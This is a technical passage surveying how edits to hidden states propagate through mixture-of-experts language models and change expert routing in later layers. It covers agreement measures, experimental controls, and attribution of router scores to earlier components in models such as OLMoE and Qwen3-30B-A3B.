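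Patrawala and colleagues approximate this response with the next layer's derivative J, so a difference Δ in the stream becomes Δ + JΔ. Along a direction where the layer responds by a factor λ, the difference is multiplied by 1 + λ. For pairs of layers with this opposition, the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output mostly had λ near −1, which nearly erases a difference in one layer, or near +0.5, which enlarges it by about half. A swap's effect may therefore vanish or grow depending on its direction. They leave open whether mixture-of-experts models behave this way. Also, λ describes only the change along a difference's own direction, and the layer may write a new difference at right angles to it.

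*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a steering vector is injected, the difference between the edited and original streams decays roughly exponentially along that vector over later layers, and the two streams become more similar in direction. The similarity could rise merely because the stream grows while the difference does not, but the decay requires later layers to cancel part of the difference along the vector. This decay is still little evidence about other directions, where the difference may be growing and later routers may be just as sensitive.

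Normalisation divides the stream by its size, so a difference weakens as the stream grows, even if no layer counteracts it. In Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows rapidly with depth while the layers' outputs grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, these outputs drop sharply around the middle of the network and recover only in the last few layers. If mixture-of-experts models follow this pattern, a swap in the second half will usually change the stream by a smaller fraction of its size than a swap in the first half.

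*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the overall effect as a product of factors, one for each step that weakens or amplifies the difference. None of these factors is guaranteed to be below one, and the theory does not determine whether the product grows or shrinks in a trained model.

Shared experts appear to limit how far the two runs' expert selections diverge. Caruzzo and colleagues gradually reduced the shared experts' output in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gravity-16B-A3B, both in the run with a worked example and in the run without. With that output removed, the routing term was 57% larger in the first model and 69% larger in the second, because the two runs' selections had moved further apart. Complete removal is a drastic change to a model, but the effect also grew gradually with smaller reductions.

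### Spread to other tokens

Attention carries the difference to later tokens. Suppose only token p differs when the next attention layer runs. In one attention head, a later token q receives a weighted sum of value vectors v_m from itself and earlier tokens, with attention weights α_qm. Its output changes by

```
α_qp (v'_p − v_p) + Σ_m (α'_qm − α_qm) v'_m
```

The edit at token p changes the attention output at a later token q in two ways. First, it changes p's value vector, and q receives that change scaled by how much it attends to p. A token that gives p 2% of its attention receives 2% of the change. Second, the edit changes how well p's key matches q's query, which shifts q's attention among all the tokens it can attend to. Tokens before p are unaffected, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

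From then on, the later tokens' streams differ from the original run, and they pass those differences to one another in the layers that follow. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an edit to one token after layer 20 can affect 27 routing decisions for that token and 27 more for each later token. A hundred later tokens add 2,700 decisions, though the difference reaching most of them will probably be much weaker. The spread continues as the model writes its answer, because it stores the edited token's keys and values and reuses them for every new token. Xu and colleagues intervene at the last position of the prompt and measure the scores for the next token, so their experiments don't include this spread.

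The depth of the edit probably matters a good deal. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B for all tokens up to a chosen position, then measured how much the computation changed for the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers near the top. They used ten maths problems and a dense model, and skipping a layer is a much cruder change than swapping an expert. Still, the result suggests that a late edit mostly reroutes the edited token, while an early one can reroute many later tokens.

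### A numerical illustration

A model with a single number per layer shows how these effects combine. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Let x be the size of the difference between the two runs:

```
x_next = a·x + b     if x is above 0.5
x_next = a·x         otherwise
```

The factor a represents everything that smoothly strengthens or weakens the difference. The threshold 0.5 represents the margin a difference must exceed to cause a swap, and b represents the jump that a swap adds.

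| a | b | Start | After 1 layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.497 | 0.26 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1.04 |

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a difference of 0.4 never causes a swap and shrinks by 10% per layer. A difference of 0.6, only 50% larger, causes a swap in every layer and grows towards 3, the value at which the 10% lost per layer equals the 0.3 added by the swap.

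Whether the difference grows or fades also depends on the margin and the jump b. If the margin were 0.35, the difference of 0.4 would also climb towards 3, and if it were 0.7, the difference of 0.6 would fade. With a smaller jump of b = 0.03, the difference of 0.6 still causes swaps at first, but they add less than the layers remove, so the difference falls below the margin after four layers and then fades. Swaps sustain themselves in this model only if b/(1 − a) exceeds the margin, which here requires b to be above 0.05. Below that, a larger edit only delays the decline. A start of 2.0 with b = 0.03 takes 21 layers to fall below the margin, and a real model may have fewer layers than that after the edit.

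When a is above 1, the difference grows even without swaps. At a = 1.1, a difference that starts at 0.4 passes the margin after three layers. If b were positive, swaps would then speed up growth that had already begun. An experimenter who saw both the difference and the number of swaps increase with depth could not conclude that the swaps had caused the growth.

If b is zero, doubling the initial difference doubles it at every later layer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports almost exactly this proportionality for small changes to a token's state in a language model, where the later difference scales with the initial one to the power 0.993. Swaps break the proportionality because a slightly larger edit may cross a margin that a smaller one does not.

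*SiftMoE* (2026), which studies replacing experts with similar ones, derives a bound of much the same form: the error after a layer is at most a factor times the previous error, plus terms for expert selection. The bound includes those terms at every layer, even when the error is too small to change a selection. It therefore limits how far the error can grow, but doesn't show whether a difference fades or lasts.

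Real differences also have a direction, which a single number can't represent. A swap can add a vector that opposes the existing difference and reduces it, as if b were negative. The margin, the factor and the jump vary across layers and tokens, so two edits of the same size to the same hidden state can have different outcomes.

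## Comparing expert choices between the original and edited runs

To measure a routing cascade, the experimenter checks how closely the expert set S from the original run matches the set S′ from the edited run, for each token at each layer after the edit.

Some papers call this kind of agreement routing consistency. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026), for instance, uses the term for agreement between two saved versions of a model on the same tokens. The term can also mean the reuse of related experts in adjacent layers within one run. An edit could reduce agreement between runs without changing this reuse, for example if it swapped three experts in every layer but the edited run still reused related experts in adjacent layers as often as the original did.

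### Measures of agreement

For one token at one layer, let z be the router's scores, p the softmax of all the scores, and g the gate weights, with zeros for unselected experts. Primes mark values from the edited run.

```
overlap             |S ∩ S'| / k
Jaccard similarity  |S ∩ S'| / |S ∪ S'|
weighted overlap    Σ_i min(g_i, g'_i)
JS divergence       ½ Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ_i p'_i ln(p'_i/m_i),   m_i = (p_i + p'_i)/2
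cosine distance     1 − (z · z') / (||z|| ||z'||)
```

Overlap is the share of the k selected experts that both runs use. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared experts by the number that appear in either set. If two sets of eight share seven experts, nine different experts appear in total, so the Jaccard similarity is 7/9, or about 0.78.

Replacing one of k selected experts lowers Jaccard similarity by 2/(k+1), which is 0.222 when k is eight and 0.286 when k is six. This can make comparisons between models misleading, as Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*. They compressed model weights to four bits, rather than editing hidden states, and recorded which experts changed. Jaccard similarity fell more in DeepSeek-V2-Lite than in OLMoE (0.130 against 0.114), even though DeepSeek-V2-Lite swapped fewer experts per selection (0.47 against 0.53).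 The number of swaps, which is k minus the number of shared experts, is a safer measure for comparing models.

Weighted overlap is the sum, over experts chosen in both runs, of the smaller of each expert's two gate weights. If each run's gate weights sum to one, it equals one when the weights are identical in both runs. Losing an expert with a gate weight of 0.25 lowers it by at least 0.25, while losing one with a gate weight of 0.05 may lower it by only 0.05. Jaccard similarity is 0.78 in both cases.

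Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares the router's probabilities for all the experts, including those that did not run. It is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2 (about 0.69) with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Papers do not always give the base, but a value above 0.69, such as the 0.71 that Zhang and colleagues report, rules out natural logarithms. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two lists of raw scores.

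Two further measures summarise all the layers after the edit:

```
changed layers       number of later layers t with S_t ≠ S'_t
first changed layer  the smallest such t
```

Xu and colleagues counted the later layers whose expert set changed after they replaced an expert in two or three layers at once. At least one other later layer changed in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5% in Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The average number of changed layers was 3.18 in Qwen and 2.27 in Gemma. A layer with one borderline swap adds as much to this count as a layer with eight new experts. The count also depends on how many layers follow the edit, so dividing it by the number of later routers makes edits at different depths easier to compare.

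### Where the measures disagree

The table gives three possible edits to the scores of the earlier four-expert layer (2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2, with k = 2) to show how much the measures can differ.

| Change in scores | Jaccard | Weighted overlap | JS divergence | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second −0.06, third +0.05 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| First +2.0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.099 | 0.052 |
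| All +1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.019 |

In the first row, expert 3 replaces expert 2, but the two score-based measures show almost no change. In the second row, the scores change a lot, but the selected experts stay the same. Weighted overlap still falls because expert 1's gate weight rises from 0.62 to 0.92. The third edit has no effect on the layer's output, but its cosine distance is about 50 times that of the swap in the first row.

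These disagreements matter most for individual tokens and layers. Over many tokens, larger score changes usually bring more expert swaps. Across 16 compression settings, Sakthivel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the average drop in Jaccard similarity and the average KL divergence of the router's probabilities. KL divergence is closely related to JS divergence.

Set measures also ignore how the experts are ranked within the set. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares fixed top-eight selection with a rule that allows 6 to 10 experts. The top-ranked expert differed between the two more often than the members of the top eight did, relative to the set's size. The average change in the selected experts' ranks would capture such reordering.

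Averaging over tokens before comparing the expert sets can also hide differences. Zhang and colleagues added up the routing weights over all the tokens of a response and took the eight highest-ranked experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request shared 7.18 of these eight experts, while refusals of different requests shared 6.71. They also computed JS divergence for each token and then averaged it, which gave 0.0135 for the first comparison and 0.349 for the second. The pooled sets were almost as similar in the second comparison as in the first, although individual tokens were routed very differently in the second.

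None of these measures shows how much swapping experts changes the layer's output, so the output has to be measured too. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models made by combining the weights of specialised ones. They fed the same hidden state to the same experts, first with the merged model's expert choices and then with a specialised model's. Where the choices differed, the combined outputs still had an average cosine similarity of 0.90–0.98. Random alternatives with the same amount of overlap and the same gate weights scored 0.11–0.15 lower.

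### An example across six layers

Suppose an experimenter edits one token's hidden state at the end of layer 20 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, then compares the experts chosen for that token in the next six layers of the original and edited runs. These numbers are invented.

| Layer | Shared experts (of 8) | Jaccard | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 22 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 23 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
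| 24 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 26 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Expert choices first change in layer 22, and four of the six layers change, with seven swaps in total. Layers 22 and 23 each have one swap, but the expert dropped in layer 23 had about a quarter of the gate weight. The selection matches the original run in layer 25 and differs again in layer 26, so we can't tell from the first changed layer whether a difference lasts.

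The mean Jaccard similarity is 0.77, almost the same as if every layer had exactly one swap. One swap in every layer and many swaps concentrated in layer 24 can therefore produce nearly the same average, which is a good reason to publish the value for each layer. Runs in which no layer changes have no first changed layer, and the experimenter should report their share separately instead of leaving them out.

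### Chance levels

Two sets of eight experts drawn at random from 128 share 8 × 8/128 = 0.5 experts on average. About 59% of pairs share none, and the mean Jaccard similarity across all pairs is 0.034. In OLMoE, which selects eight of 64 experts, two random sets share one expert on average.

Real routers don't use their experts evenly, so unrelated tokens often share more than this. If expert i runs for a fraction q_i of tokens, two independently chosen tokens share Σ q_i² experts on average, which is lowest when all experts are used equally often. As an extreme example, if four of the 128 experts ran for every token and the rest split the remaining four places evenly, unrelated tokens would share 4.13 experts on average. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a milder version, a "standing committee" of experts that are used often whatever the subject of the text.

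The experimenter can get a better chance level by pairing unrelated tokens from the original run and measuring how many experts the two tokens share at each layer. The same pairs give chance levels for JS divergence and cosine distance, for which no simple formula exists.

### Filling a source-by-target matrix

A full measurement edits one source layer at a time and follows the effect to every later router:

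1. Run the unedited model over a fixed text and record each token's router scores, expert set and gate weights at every layer.
2. Edit one token's hidden state at source layer s, run the model over the same text with all routers free to choose, and record the same quantities.
3. Compare the two runs at each later layer t and enter the result in row s, column t.
4. Repeat for every source layer, scaling the edit to the same fraction of the stream's size each time.
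5. Repeat for many texts and average the matrices.

Qwen3-30B-A3B needs 47 edited runs per text when edits are made at the end of a layer, and these runs fill 1,128 cells of the matrix. Each row shows how one edit's effect changes with depth, and each column shows which source layers affect a given router. If edits are made before the source layer's own router, the matrix also has a diagonal, which records rerouting at the edited layer and isn't part of the cascade.

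Both runs must process identical text. If each run generates its own continuation, the edited run may choose a different word, and the routers then process different tokens. This can easily happen, because changes in routing affect how the model ranks possible next words. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds noise to the routing while keeping the preceding text and the model's weights fixed. As the noise increases, the word the model originally ranked first falls further down its list.

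Changing the text can also affect routing much more than changing the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a refusal-inducing prefix to coding or translation requests gave JS divergences below 0.04 on the tokens of the original request, compared with 0.41 between coding and translation requests. The usual solution is to save the original run's output and feed it word by word to both runs. The edited model then reads some words it would not have written, so this method measures how routing responds to the edit but not how the model would route when writing freely.

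The edited token and the tokens after it need separate matrices. If an edit causes two swaps at its own position and none at the next 99 tokens, the average is 0.02 swaps per token, which looks like no effect. Tokens before the edit provide a check because the edit can't affect them. Any difference there comes from numerical noise or a programming error.

Tokens from the same text are not independent tests. Wang et al. and Sakthivel et al. both estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

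### Controls

Some differences between runs may have nothing to do with the edit. An experimenter can measure these by running the unedited model twice, and again with a vector of zeros inserted by the same code as the real edit. In Sakthivel and colleagues' setup, repeated runs matched bit for bit. When they forced the model to follow its own recorded expert choices, its prediction loss matched the original to six decimal places, so the forcing code had no measurable effect. On other hardware and software, repeated runs may differ slightly through rounding, which can change the expert chosen when two are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments at 32-bit precision, which reduces this risk.

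Each layer needs its own background level. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measures the Jaccard similarity of expert selections under slight input noise and finds them least stable in the last four of the model's 32 layers. A rise in swaps near the end of a network may therefore reflect less stable routers there rather than a growing cascade.

A random vector of the same length as the edit tests whether the edit's direction matters. Several random vectors are better than one, since any single vector might happen to point towards a nearby boundary. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because only about a quarter of a random vector's length lies in directions that affect a router's scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a steering vector may have more of its length in those directions. A second set of random vectors, matched to the steering vector's length in those directions at the first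 later router, would show whether the steering vector still causes more swaps.

Testing several strengths is necessary because an expert swap occurs only when the edit is strong enough to cross a threshold. With only one strength, an experimenter could mistake a vector just below the threshold for one that has no influence on routing.

### Testing one router without the layers in between

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, ran a test that leaves out propagation on purpose. They built small models with 16 routed experts per layer, two of which run for each token. Each router reads the ordinary hidden state x and also a separate routing state s, which accumulates an update from every layer and which the experts never receive. The test scales down the routing state's contribution to the scores:

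```
z(λ) = W_x x + λ W_s s
```

At λ = 1 the router works normally, and at λ = 0 the routing state has no direct effect on its choice. Javat and Kazakov kept x and s at their original values, recomputed only that router, and did not rerun the later layers.

| λ | Changed expert sets, SmolLM2-based model | Changed expert sets, Gemma-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 35% |
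| 0.25 | 54% | 52% |
| 0 | 87.6% | 69.9% |

These results are good evidence that the routers depend on the routing state, but not that a change in one layer cascades through later ones. Each router received inputs from an undisturbed run, and the changed experts' outputs never entered the stream, so later layers couldn't amplify or cancel the difference. The 87.6% figure is an average over many separate one-router tests, so it doesn't mean that a change in one layer would alter 87.6% of the selections after it.

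To measure later effects, Javat and Kazakov removed one layer's update to the routing state at one token in a separate experiment and let the rest of the model run normally. The later expert sets they compared had an average Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.080 in the SmolLM2-based model and 0.195 in the Gemma-based one. With two experts per token, a single swap gives a distance of 2/3, so if every changed set had just one swap, about 12% and 29% of these selections changed. The first experiment removed the whole routing state's contribution and this one removed only one update, so the drop from 87.6% to 12% does not measure how quickly the effect fades.

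Wang and colleagues' work has a similar limit. They gave a specialised model's router the merged model's hidden states, one layer at a time. Of the expert sets that differed between the two models, 78–97% changed when they replaced only the router's input but not when they replaced only its weights. They caution that different expert choices in earlier layers may have helped produce the changed inputs.

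A one-router test of a hidden-state edit is most useful alongside the full run. The experimenter adds the edit δ to the original stream just before a later router and recomputes only that router's selection. In the full run, the same δ has passed through all the layers between the source and that router. If the full run has more swaps at that router than the one-router test, the layers in between have made the difference more disruptive to routing, and if it has fewer, they have counteracted it.

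## Which earlier components influence later routers

The residual stream is a sum of everything earlier components have added to it, so a later router's scores are also a sum. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to trace each router's scores to their sources in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, which has 32 layers of eight experts and selects two per token. Most of their results come from splitting up the scores from ordinary runs. In a few tests they removed an expert's contribution or swapped experts, but they did not edit hidden states directly.

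### Splitting a score into contributions

Let e be the token's embedding, and let a_s and y_s be the outputs of the attention and expert layers at layer s, counting from 0. The router in layer t receives the sum of these, divided by the stream's size r_t and multiplied by the learned normalisation weights c_t. Its scores are therefore

```
z_t =   W_t (c_t ⊙ e) / r_t
      + Σ_{s ≤ t}  W_t (c_t ⊙ a_s) / r_t
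      + Σ_{s < t}  W_t (c_t ⊙ y_s) / r_t
```

Each term is a list of numbers, one per expert, giving that component's contribution to each expert's score. An expert layer's term splits into one part for each selected expert, and an attention layer's term splits into parts for each attention head and each token it attends to.

The terms add up exactly because Li and colleagues divide all of them by the same r_t, the stream's size in the original run. Actually removing a component would change that size, but in a router without bias terms the change would not affect the ranking of the remaining scores.

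A hidden-state edit δ adds a term of the same form, W_t(c_t ⊙ δ) divided by the stream's size in the edited run. This term is the edit's direct contribution and excludes any changes the edit causes in later layers' terms.

### Variance as a measure of influence

Li and colleagues measure a component's influence on a router by the variance of its contributions across that router's experts. A component that adds 0.8 to every expert's score has zero variance, and removing it does not change the ranking. Doubling all of a component's contributions quadruples the variance.

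The table splits the scores of the earlier four-expert layer (k = 2) into invented contributions.

| Source | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Attention layers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| First expert layer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second expert layer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.22 |
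| Total score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

Without the first expert layer's contribution, the scores would be 1.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.3, and expert 3 would replace expert 2. The second expert layer's contribution has more than four times the variance of the first's, but without it the scores would be 1.2, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7, and the router would still select experts 1 and 2. Variance measures how much a component's contribution differs between experts, but whether those differences change the selection depends on the other contributions.

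The variances of the four contributions add up to 0.27, less than the total variance of 0.44, because the contributions here mostly favour the same experts. Two components that push strongly in opposite directions would each have a high variance but little combined effect.

Li and colleagues also treat a positive contribution as promoting an expert and a negative one as inhibiting it, but the effect depends on what the other experts receive. In the table, the first expert layer adds 0.1 to expert 3's score but 0.2 to the average expert's, so it puts expert 3 at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues found that attention layers' negative contributions were generally larger than their positive ones, except in Mixtral, but a negative contribution that is the same for every expert inhibits none of them.

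### Influence from layer to layer

Li and colleagues mapped influence between layers using the first 32 tokens of each of 5,000 web text samples. They averaged the variance for every pair of an earlier component and a later router. They excluded each sample's first token, whose contributions follow a different pattern.

The token embedding's influence falls quickly with depth. In OLMoE, it is strong in the first two expert layers and much weaker after that. Attention has its largest influence on the router in layer 0, and an attention layer's influence generally fades as the receiving router gets deeper. From layer 4 onwards, expert layers usually influence OLMoE's routers more than attention layers do. This suggests that an edit usually affects later routers more by changing the outputs of expert layers than by changing those of attention layers. However, the map measures the influence of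 whole outputs, and an edit may change only a small part of them.

Some expert layers strongly influence many later routers and appear as stripes on the map. In OLMoE these are layers 1 and 4, and their influence does not decline steadily with distance. A layer's output vector stays the same in the stream once written, so its direct contribution can change with depth only because the stream's size and the routers' weights change. The other three models also have stripes, though some mark layers that are influential only relative to their neighbours. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, some attention layers form stripes too. The OLMoE map looked much the same on mathematical text.

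OLMoE's largest outputs, measured after normalisation, tend to come from deep layers, but many of these have a lower variance than layers 1 and 4, so output size alone doesn't explain the stripes.

Individual attention heads also influence later routers, because they bring in information from other tokens. Li and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The heads that find the right name contributed more to the last router's scores than heads with no clear role in the task. An edit to the hidden state at "Mary" could therefore affect routing at the final token through these heads.

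### Subtracting one expert's scores

A few experts account for much of the influence on later routers in OLMoE. Expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 both have their strongest influence around layer 6, with a second peak near layer 10. The influence of expert 30 in layer 2 grows steadily across later layers and peaks in the last one.

To test whether high variance goes with changes in ranking, Li and colleagues subtracted each layer-1 expert's contribution from the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15. They then computed the average absolute ranking variation (AARV) of the originally selected experts:

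```
AARV = (1/k) Σ_{i in S} | rank(i) − rank'(i) |
```

S is the original expert set, and rank and rank' are an expert's positions before and after the subtraction. In the four-expert example, subtracting the first expert layer's contribution moves expert 2 from second to third place, so AARV is 0.5. Subtracting the second expert layer's contribution swaps experts 1 and 2, which gives an AARV of 1 even though the expert set stays the same. With eight selected experts, swapping the eighth and ninth changes the set but gives an AARV of only 0.125, compared with 0.25 for swapping the first and second. AARV therefore combines changes in which experts are selected with reordering within the set, which affects only gate weights.

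Expert 9 in layer 1 changed the expert rankings in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than any other layer-1 expert. Layer-1 experts with higher variance tended to cause larger rank changes, as measured by AARV, but the relationship was far from exact. The Spearman correlation between variance and AARV, which is 1 when both rank the experts in the same order, was 0.595 for layer 5, 0.708 for layer 10 and 0.580 for layer 15.

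Li and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but it is narrow because they subtracted numbers from a router's scores without letting the rest of the network respond. They also calculated variance and AARV from the same contributions, so some correlation between the two follows from the arithmetic. The result supports variance as a rough guide to a component's direct effect on rankings, at least for one layer of one model.

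### Removing an expert's output

Removing an expert's output from the stream changes the inputs to later layers, which may then change their outputs too. Li and colleagues compared this removal with a more restricted one for expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4, with expert 18 in layer 1 as a control. Among the layer-1 experts, the control had the second-largest variance at layer 10.

In the restricted version, they subtracted the expert's contributions from later scores, which could change the selection of experts. They then restored the expert layers' original outputs, so changes in selection could not spread through them. Subtracting expert 9's contributions removed layer 1's stripe, and subtracting expert 14's removed layer 4's. Both stripes remained when they subtracted the control expert's contributions.

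In the second version, they set the expert's output to zero and let later layers respond.

| Output set to zero | Layer 1's influence | Layer 4's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 9, layer 1 | gone | gone |
| Expert 14, layer 4 | faint | gone |
| Expert 18, layer 1 (control) | remains | remains |

Removing expert 9's output eliminated layer 4's influence as well as layer 1's. Li and colleagues conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14, and that both are needed to strongly influence layer 5 and later layers. This is close to a routing cascade, in which a change at layer 1 alters which expert runs at layer 4. But the influence map can't show whether the router stopped selecting expert 14 or still selected it, with a changed input that led to a weaker output.

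The faint stripe in the table's second row needs a different explanation, because expert 14 runs after layer 1 has written its output. Removing expert 14 cannot change that output or the later routers' weights. Under the score formula, the removal can weaken layer 1's direct contribution only by making the stream larger at the later routers. This could happen if expert 14's output normally cancels part of the stream. Li and colleagues mention the attention in layer 5 and the normalisation step after it as possible causes. Expert 14 may therefore influence later routing partly by changing how strongly those routers respond to everything else in the stream.

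### Replacing the lowest-ranked expert

Most experts do not have this much influence. In another OLMoE test, Li and colleagues replaced the eighth-ranked selected expert with the ninth-ranked, the tenth-ranked or the last of the 64. The map of influence between expert layers barely changed in any case. The researchers suggest that the selected experts are redundant, so the others provide most of what the missing one would have contributed.

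A simpler explanation is that the eighth expert's gate weight is small and can never exceed 0.125. At that weight, even an expert with a unique function would usually change the layer's output only slightly. The test can't distinguish redundancy between experts from the low weight of the one replaced. Either way, it suggests that swaps at the cut-off barely change a layer's overall influence.

Later routers can select different experts for a token even when the influence map is unchanged. Variance does not depend on which experts a contribution favours. Contributions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 have the same variance as −0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, but the largest value is for expert 2 in the first list and expert 3 in the second. The map also averages over many tokens, and a token near a boundary can change experts after a shift too small to affect the average. Xu and colleagues found in two other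 models that replacing experts in two or three layers usually changed the selection in at least one other later layer. That finding is compatible with a nearly constant influence map.

Li and colleagues also changed the number of selected experts in OLMoE from 8 to 4, 16 or 64. The pattern of influence persisted each time, though its magnitudes changed slightly. When all 64 experts run, no expert can replace another, so the pattern does not depend on top-k selection. A high-influence layer on this map strongly affects later router scores, but not necessarily through changes in which of its experts are selected.

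### Comparing variance with full removal

Javat and Kazakov independently tested the method on ordinary mixture-of-experts models they had built alongside their models with a separate routing state. They removed one earlier component at a time, let the effects carry through the rest of the model, and measured the change in the gap between the second-ranked expert, which the router had selected, and the third-ranked one, which it had not. They then checked how well various scores from the original run predicted which removals had the largest effects.

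| Score from the original run | Rank correlation, SmolLM2 / Gemma | Largest source found, SmolLM2 / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across experts | 0.65 / 0.67 | 9% / 38% |
| Contribution to the gap itself | 0.57 / 0.62 | 21% / 39% |
| Length of the component's output | 0.66 / 0.60 | 32% / 26% |
| Gradient times output | 0.72 / 0.78 | 33% / 52% |
| How recent the layer is | 0.13 / 0.23 | 9% / 33% |

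The variance score ranked components in roughly the right order but often missed the most influential one. In the SmolLM2-based model, the length of a component's output vector, which doesn't depend on the router's weights, gave a similar correlation and identified the most influential component more than three times as often. Variance was better than length in the Gemma-based model.

The best predictor multiplied each output by a gradient, the rate at which the gap would change if that output changed slightly. Unlike the direct contributions, the gradient includes effects that pass through the attention and expert layers in between, as do the derivatives in Xu and colleagues' recurrence. The predictor's advantage suggests that these indirect effects matter for later routing, so a map of direct contributions will misstate the influence of some components. Even this predictor missed the most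 influential source in about half of the Gemma cases and two-thirds of the SmolLM2 ones. Both models are small, and sources of influence may be easier or harder to rank in larger ones.

### Experts with unusually large outputs

Some of the most influential experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B also produce extreme outputs. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a super expert as one whose largest output value is in the top 0.5% of all experts and above a tenth of the model's maximum. The expert must also be in a layer where extreme values first build up in the stream. Only three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts qualify, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3 (numbers 68, 92 and 82, respectively). Their largest output values were between 430 and 744, while no other expert exceeded 64.

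Li and colleagues found that expert 68 strongly influences the next router but loses most of that influence soon after. Expert 92 has the highest variance across all later layers, and expert 82 has a smaller but lasting influence. Experts with extreme outputs do not always have high influence scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two super experts rank 55th and 7th by the variance of their contributions in the next layers. Mixtral's single super expert ranks 8th by this measure, but its variance is relatively high in layers 28 to 31, the last four in the model.

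These rankings may miss much of what super experts do, because Li and colleagues' main results exclude the first token of a text. Su and colleagues found that the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B gives these experts exceptionally high scores for that token. The super experts write extreme values into the token's stream, and later tokens then attend heavily to it. When Su and colleagues skipped the three super experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90%, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems dropped from 90% to 42%. Skipping three random experts made almost no difference.

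Su and colleagues did not measure how this changed the routers' selections. But when later tokens lose most of their attention to the first token, their attention outputs change, and those outputs feed into their routers' scores. An early edit to the first token that stops the router from selecting a super expert could therefore reroute many tokens. After the extreme values have formed, the first token itself is probably harder to reroute, because any given edit is much smaller relative to its residual stream.

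### Why some influence might last

Li and colleagues suggest that routers in different layers have partly aligned weights. An expert's output that affects one router's scores would then also affect the scores of many later routers. They infer this alignment from the stripes and do not compare the router weights directly, so it remains a hypothesis.

The stripes show that several routers respond to the same output vector, but this requires only one shared direction, and the routers could otherwise respond to quite different parts of the residual stream. Ye and colleagues found that the router-visible part of the hidden state changes substantially from one layer to the next, which is evidence against widespread sharing between adjacent routers. They also found that router weights concentrate on the largest coordinates of the hidden state. This suggests that an expert could have a lasting influence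 by writing large values to a few coordinates that many later routers weight heavily, even if those routers share little else.

Labzin and colleagues also found inconclusive evidence on this point. In OLMoE, they used one linear rule to predict the router-relevant part of the state from one layer to the next. The rule explained only 5% of the variation in each layer's own coordinates, but 49% after they rotated the layers' coordinates to match, so the routers seem to use related information. The 5% figure doesn't show that the router weights are unaligned, because the original coordinates came from a separate decomposition of each router. The researchers also found that averaging or sharing router weights between layers badly harmed the models. Since expert numbers are arbitrary in each layer, this harm would probably occur even if all the routers responded to the same directions.

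*Beyond the Previous Layer* (2026) reports that in OLMoE and JetMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, a layer's expert choices could be predicted more accurately from the choices in the preceding layer and earlier layers than from those in the preceding layer alone. An earlier choice could improve the prediction without influencing the later one, for example if both depend on the same feature of the text.

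One direct test of the alignment hypothesis would be to measure how much of an influential expert's output, such as that of expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1, lies in each later router's visible space. Comparing this amount with the amount for other experts' outputs of the same length would show whether the influential expert's output has an unusual direction. Comparing the routers' visible spaces with one another would show whether they share many directions or only the few that this expert uses.

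## Holding later expert choices fixed to isolate the effect of rerouting

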